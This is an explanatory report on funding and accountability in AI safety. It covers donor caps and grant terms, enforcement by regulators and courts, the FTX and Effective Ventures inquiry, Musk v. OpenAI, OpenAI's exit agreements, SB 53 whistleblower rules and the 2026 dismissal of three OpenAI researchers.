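For most groups, the most valuable grant terms are multi-year, unrestricted funding, ideally paid in full at the start. A donor who renews a grant every year can punish a group for a report by declining to renew, without explanation. Paying for three years in advance prevents this, and leaving the money unrestricted keeps the donor from insisting on a particular line of research. The group should take cash, or sell donated shares on the day they arrive, so that its savings don't depend on the company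 it studies.

A written agreement must guarantee the group's freedom to publish. The donor may see a draft a few weeks early to point out mistakes or confidential information, but shouldn't be able to delay publication beyond a fixed date or ask for changes to the conclusions. The agreement should also let the group name the donor and criticise the company in public. If the donor objects to this, it is useful for the group to know before taking the money.

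An organisation that caps the share of its income from any one donor should count an AI company, its foundation, its founders and its employees as one donor, because a fall in the company's share price or a public quarrel could affect them all at once. If the cap is a fraction c of total income, the most the organisation can accept from that donor is its other income multiplied by c ÷ (1 − c). With a cap of one-third, that is half of its other income.

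Suppose a research group has $3 million a year from other sources, and the founder of an AI company offers another $3 million a year. The company's employees already want to give $500,000. Under a one-third cap, the group can take $1.5 million a year from the founder and employees combined, so it accepts the employees' $500,000 and $1 million from the founder.

| Source of income | Per year | Share |
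|---|---|---|
| Large foundation | $1.4 million | 31% |
| Government grant | $0.8 million | 18% |
| Other donors | $0.8 million | 18% |
| Founder of an AI company | $1.0 million | 22% |
| Employees of the same company | $0.5 million | 11% |
| Total | $4.5 million | 100% |

If the founder pays all three years in advance, a quarrel in the first year would not reduce the group's funding until the fourth. If the founder paid yearly instead and every donor linked to the company left at once, the group would lose a third of its income. With six months of reserves, it could carry on unchanged for 18 months, probably long enough to find other donors or shrink in an orderly way.

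Because of the cap, the group turns down $2 million a year that could have paid for perhaps ten researchers. The group could ask the founder to give that money to a pooled fund whose staff choose the grants, or to offer it as matching funds, which the group could claim as it finds other donors. At a one-third cap, each extra $2 from other donors would let the group accept another $1 from the founder.

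A group can exceed the cap without anyone noticing when money reaches it through an intermediary. If the large foundation in the table got a fifth of its funds from the same company's employees, another $280,000 of the group's income would come indirectly from that company, and the true share would be about 40%. The group should ask each intermediary for this proportion once a year. Coefficient Giving and Longview will increasingly need to know their own figure, since many of the new donors are likely to seek their advice.

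A small group with no other offers can't expect to get every term it wants. If it mostly does technical research, it should insist on several years' funding up front, because a donor is most likely to hurt it by withdrawing money and causing it to lose staff. If its work could lead it to criticise the company, it should prioritise freedom to publish, even if that means accepting a smaller gift.

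## Enforcement by regulators, courts and staff

A research group with a signed gift agreement can sue a donor who breaks it. Few other safeguards in AI safety give anyone the power to enforce them. If Coefficient Giving ignored its own conflict-of-interest policy, for example, a rejected applicant would have no contract to rely on. An official with legal powers would have to intervene, or someone inside the organisation would have to speak up.

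### Who can act

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US state attorneys general | Demand records, sue to recover assets or remove directors | They choose their own cases and have few staff |
| Charity Commission for England and Wales | Demand records, freeze accounts, suspend or remove trustees | It covers only charities |
| Tax authorities | Tax self-dealing and excessive pay, withdraw tax exemption | Confidentiality rules hide most of their work |
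| A charity's own directors | Sue on the charity's behalf | They may share the conflict of interest |
| Donors | Enforce conditions they attached to their own gifts | They must prove the conditions and sue in time |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | Sue directors for ignoring its public purpose | They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
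| Employees | Report what they see, sue over retaliation | They risk their jobs |

The public is not on this list because American law treats the attorney general as its representative. A January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), explains that until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. A charitable trust is property given for a charitable purpose. That year the state's supreme court let trustees and others with a "special interest" sue as well, partly because attorneys general can't watch every charity. It still barred the general public from suing, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

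Grantees also have little legal recourse. Nobody has a legal right to a grant or a renewal, so a group that loses its funding usually has no grounds to sue, even if a grantmaker favoured a friend. In England and Wales, people with an interest in a charity can sometimes go to court over how its trustees run it, but they normally need the Charity Commission's permission.

Without these limits, a funder that turned down hundreds of applicants a year could spend much of its budget on lawyers. But the limits also mean that the people most likely to notice favouritism have to persuade a busy official to investigate it.

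Tax authorities are unlikely to make up for weak enforcement elsewhere. Anyone can send the US Internal Revenue Service a complaint about a charity, but the agency audits well under 1% of charities' returns each year and can't tell the complainant what it found. No tax authority is publicly known to have penalised an AI safety funder over a conflict of interest.

### FTX's money and Effective Ventures

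The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a few of his colleagues. By September it had committed about $160 million across all causes. Around $30 million of this was for AI safety, which quickly made the fund one of the largest in the field. It gave $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX entities that year, and the Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million. Bankman-Fried's businesses also invested $500 million in Anthropic, so he had a large stake in an AI company while his fund paid researchers to study the dangers of AI.

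Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Long-Term Future Fund. Two of the British charity's trustees also worked with its donor, the FTX Foundation. Nick Beckstead was the foundation's chief executive, and the philosopher William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

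| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's team resigns and warns that it probably can't honour many grants |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 19 November 2022 | Effective Ventures reports a serious incident to the Charity Commission |
| 2 December 2022 | The trustees tell the Commission that they have excluded their two conflicted colleagues |
| 19 December 2022 | The Commission opens a statutory inquiry |
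| December 2023 | Effective Ventures announces a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate |
| 22 May 2024 | The Commission publishes its findings |

According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money when it made its report. The other trustees set this money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who need to handle money that may have come from a crime. Beckstead and MacAskill became "non-participating" trustees, excluded from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

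The recusals were well designed, but they came after the money had arrived. The Commission found that before FTX collapsed, it was sometimes unclear whether the two men were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise or report them. New trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse.

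The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX donations or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. This is reassuring, though a charity that doesn't ask trustees for disclosures leaves investigators fewer records to check. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed what it called a finding of no wrongdoing, which fairly describes how the trustees handled the collapse. But the Commission also found that the charity had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew.

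### The investigation, the settlement and the reforms

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published a short summary but not the full report.

The summary left open whether anyone should have been more suspicious. *TIME* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several leaders of effective altruism about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier, though not about the later fraud. Other grantees would have found a published account of who heard these warnings, and whether those people told the charities' boards, more useful than the finding about the fraud.

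FTX's creditors had a more direct remedy. US bankruptcy law often allows a failed company's estate, which gathers its assets for creditors, to recover gifts the company made in its last two years, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. The British charity returned $4,246,503. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse* reports that the British and American charities together agreed to repay $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

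The Alignment Research Center decided to return its grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Some other grantees had never received the money the Future Fund promised them, and others had already spent it on salaries. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for help, which probably saved some projects but also made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

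| Reform at Effective Ventures | What happened |
|---|---|
| New trustees disclose potential conflicts | Introduced in October 2022, before the collapse |
| End the overlap with FTX | Both trustees resigned during the inquiry |
| Strengthen finance and legal teams | Done, according to the Commission |
| Train trustees and staff on conflicts | The Commission reported the gap but didn't confirm that training had begun |
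| Turn the projects into separate organisations | Giving What We Can, which promotes charitable pledges, left in 2024 and 80,000 Hours in 2025 |

Splitting up Effective Ventures was the most important of these reforms, because a single board had been responsible for organisations with different donors and interests. Those organisations are now independent of one another, but several still depend heavily on Coefficient Giving for funding. A small group of people in effective altruism also drew up advice for other organisations on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, but nobody had the power to enforce it.

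### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, when it was a young nonprofit. He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had turned a charity into a business for private gain. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), four of the original 26 claims against it remained three weeks before the trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (abusing a relationship of trust) and unjust enrichment. Microsoft faced a claim that it had helped the breach of trust.

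OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, partly because he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which legally owned it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor who gives for a specific charitable purpose can enforce that purpose, even if the gift passes through an intermediary that follows the donor's advice. The ruling could matter to the Anthropic employees who are about to give away shares through such funds.

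Musk still had to prove his claim that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In Fortune (2025), the law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari said that a donor can't control a nonprofit's conversion "without a binding legal contract". The judge was more favourable to Musk, and left for trial the question of whether emails and conversations had created the conditions.

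After a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form covered only the time limits, so the jury did not rule on the merits of his claims. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim (The American Bazaar). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the case.

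Musk argued that he discovered the truth only in 2023 because OpenAI had changed gradually and kept reassuring him. But Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit's terms in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Donors who accept reassurances for years can lose the right to sue. California's attorney general generally has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, while most of Musk's claims had a time limit of three years or less.

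Musk said he would appeal and called the outcome "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It's hard to see such a precedent in a verdict about deadlines, and the January ruling helps donors. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought successful appeals on such grounds were very rare. No appeal ruling is known as of early December 2026.

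The remedies Musk requested show another weakness of relying on donors for enforcement. In January 2026 he asked for more than $100 billion from the OpenAI nonprofit for himself, which would have badly damaged the charity he said he was defending. In April he asked the court to send the money to the charity instead, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that the court had already barred Musk from suing on the nonprofit's behalf. It also argued that under California law only the attorney general, a fellow director or enough of a charity's members can ask a court to remove a director. Musk also runs a competing AI company, so he had his own reasons to want OpenAI weakened.

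Yet the case produced more evidence about OpenAI than any public investigation has. In private notes from 2017, which OpenAI had to hand over, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The judge thought one could read the notes as evidence that Brockman intended to deceive, but made no finding that he had deceived anyone. The trial also produced much of the testimony about OpenAI's board, including Kolter's account of the delays his committee had requested.

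### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he was risking made up 85% of his family's wealth.

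A non-disparagement agreement is an especially harmful safeguard failure because it stops the people who know most about a company from criticising it after they leave. They no longer depend on the company for their salaries, so without the agreement they would have much less to fear from speaking out than current employees do.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take shares back. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

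This was a quick and valuable result, but OpenAI could still affect what the shares were worth to their owners. To turn shares into cash, former staff of a private company usually depend on occasional sales that the company arranges. When lawmakers asked whether OpenAI could exclude people from these sales, it repeated that it had never cancelled vested shares, which didn't answer the question.

An earlier dismissal had raised doubts about what staff could tell directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund before joining OpenAI, sent the board a memo about weak security. *OpenAI #8*, by Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi), summarises Aschenbrenner's account that OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing the memo and later dismissed him for leaking information that he says was harmless. OpenAI had not responded in detail when the post appeared, so this is only Aschenbrenner's side.

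### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of these models from punishing certain employees who report concerns, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

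The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This high standard of proof helps employees who can't see their managers' private messages.

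The law's main weakness is that it covers few people and few kinds of report. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team or a contractor might not qualify. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but not to evaluators or journalists. It also excludes reports of ordinary conflicts of interest, such as an executive steering research money to a friend, unless the conflict also creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law's other rules.

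### The three dismissals of 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The following week, the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Their letter was public by 9 October.

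| Employee | The employee's account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | He was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR |
| Balesni | He worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, with the knowledge of directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
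| Wang | She accidentally opened a sensitive email because nobody had removed her authorised access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues denied leaking a story about new AI designs to The Information, and said the story had harmed their work. They also wrote that they had heard rumours about a shared board memo, but that OpenAI had never asked them about it. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for staff who work with outside safety organisations.

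OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what each person had done.

The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation. Someone with access to dated copies of the policies and the messages to METR could probably settle this in a few weeks. The Safety and Security Committee should have an outside lawyer review these documents and publish a conclusion, because unclear rules could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if these dismissals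 were justified.

None of the three bodies is known to have replied publicly. OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators partly met the first request, but Altman had promised such access before the dismissals. SB 53 might not have helped Korbak, since it doesn't protect disclosures to METR.

### Speed, evidence and results

| Route | Time taken | Access to evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Commission and Effective Ventures | 17 months from opening the inquiry to the report | Could compel documents from the charity and others | Formal advice and a public list of weaknesses |
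| FTX's bankruptcy estate | About 13 months from the bankruptcy to the announced settlement | FTX's own records and court powers | $26.8 million repaid |
| Attorneys general and OpenAI | More than a year | Private negotiation and company records | Binding terms, including nonprofit control |
| Musk's lawsuit | 21 months from the federal filing to the verdict | Internal messages and sworn testimony | No court order, but many documents became public |
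| Former staff and journalists, on exit agreements | About a week from the first report | Documents that staff had kept | OpenAI released most former employees |
| Letter from the three dismissed employees | No known reply after about two months | Their own knowledge | None that can be traced to the letter |

Staff can act fastest because they already know what happened. But the exit agreements had been in use for years before anyone publicised them, and the publicity worked because it embarrassed a company that was trying to recruit scarce researchers. A less visible charity might have ignored the story.

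Regulators can demand documents, but the public may see very little of what they obtain. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies need not publish much. Lawsuits expose more, but they require a plaintiff with standing and a lot of money, and most conflicts in AI safety grantmaking have no such plaintiff.

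Attorneys general obtained the strongest changes at OpenAI because it needed their agreement before restructuring, and they could refuse until it accepted better terms. Officials have much less bargaining power over a funder that isn't asking for permission, so its donors and grantees should agree on an enforcer while they are still giving or receiving money.

In a case discussed in the OpenAI ruling, a donor gave the University of California, Los Angeles, money for a professorship, on condition that the money would pass to another medical school if the university broke the terms. When the donor sued, a California court allowed the case to proceed. A donor to an AI safety organisation could copy this by naming a second charity to receive any unspent money if the first abandoned its purpose. The second charity would then have a reason to watch the first closely, and could be given a written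 right to sue that would last even after the donor had lost interest or died.
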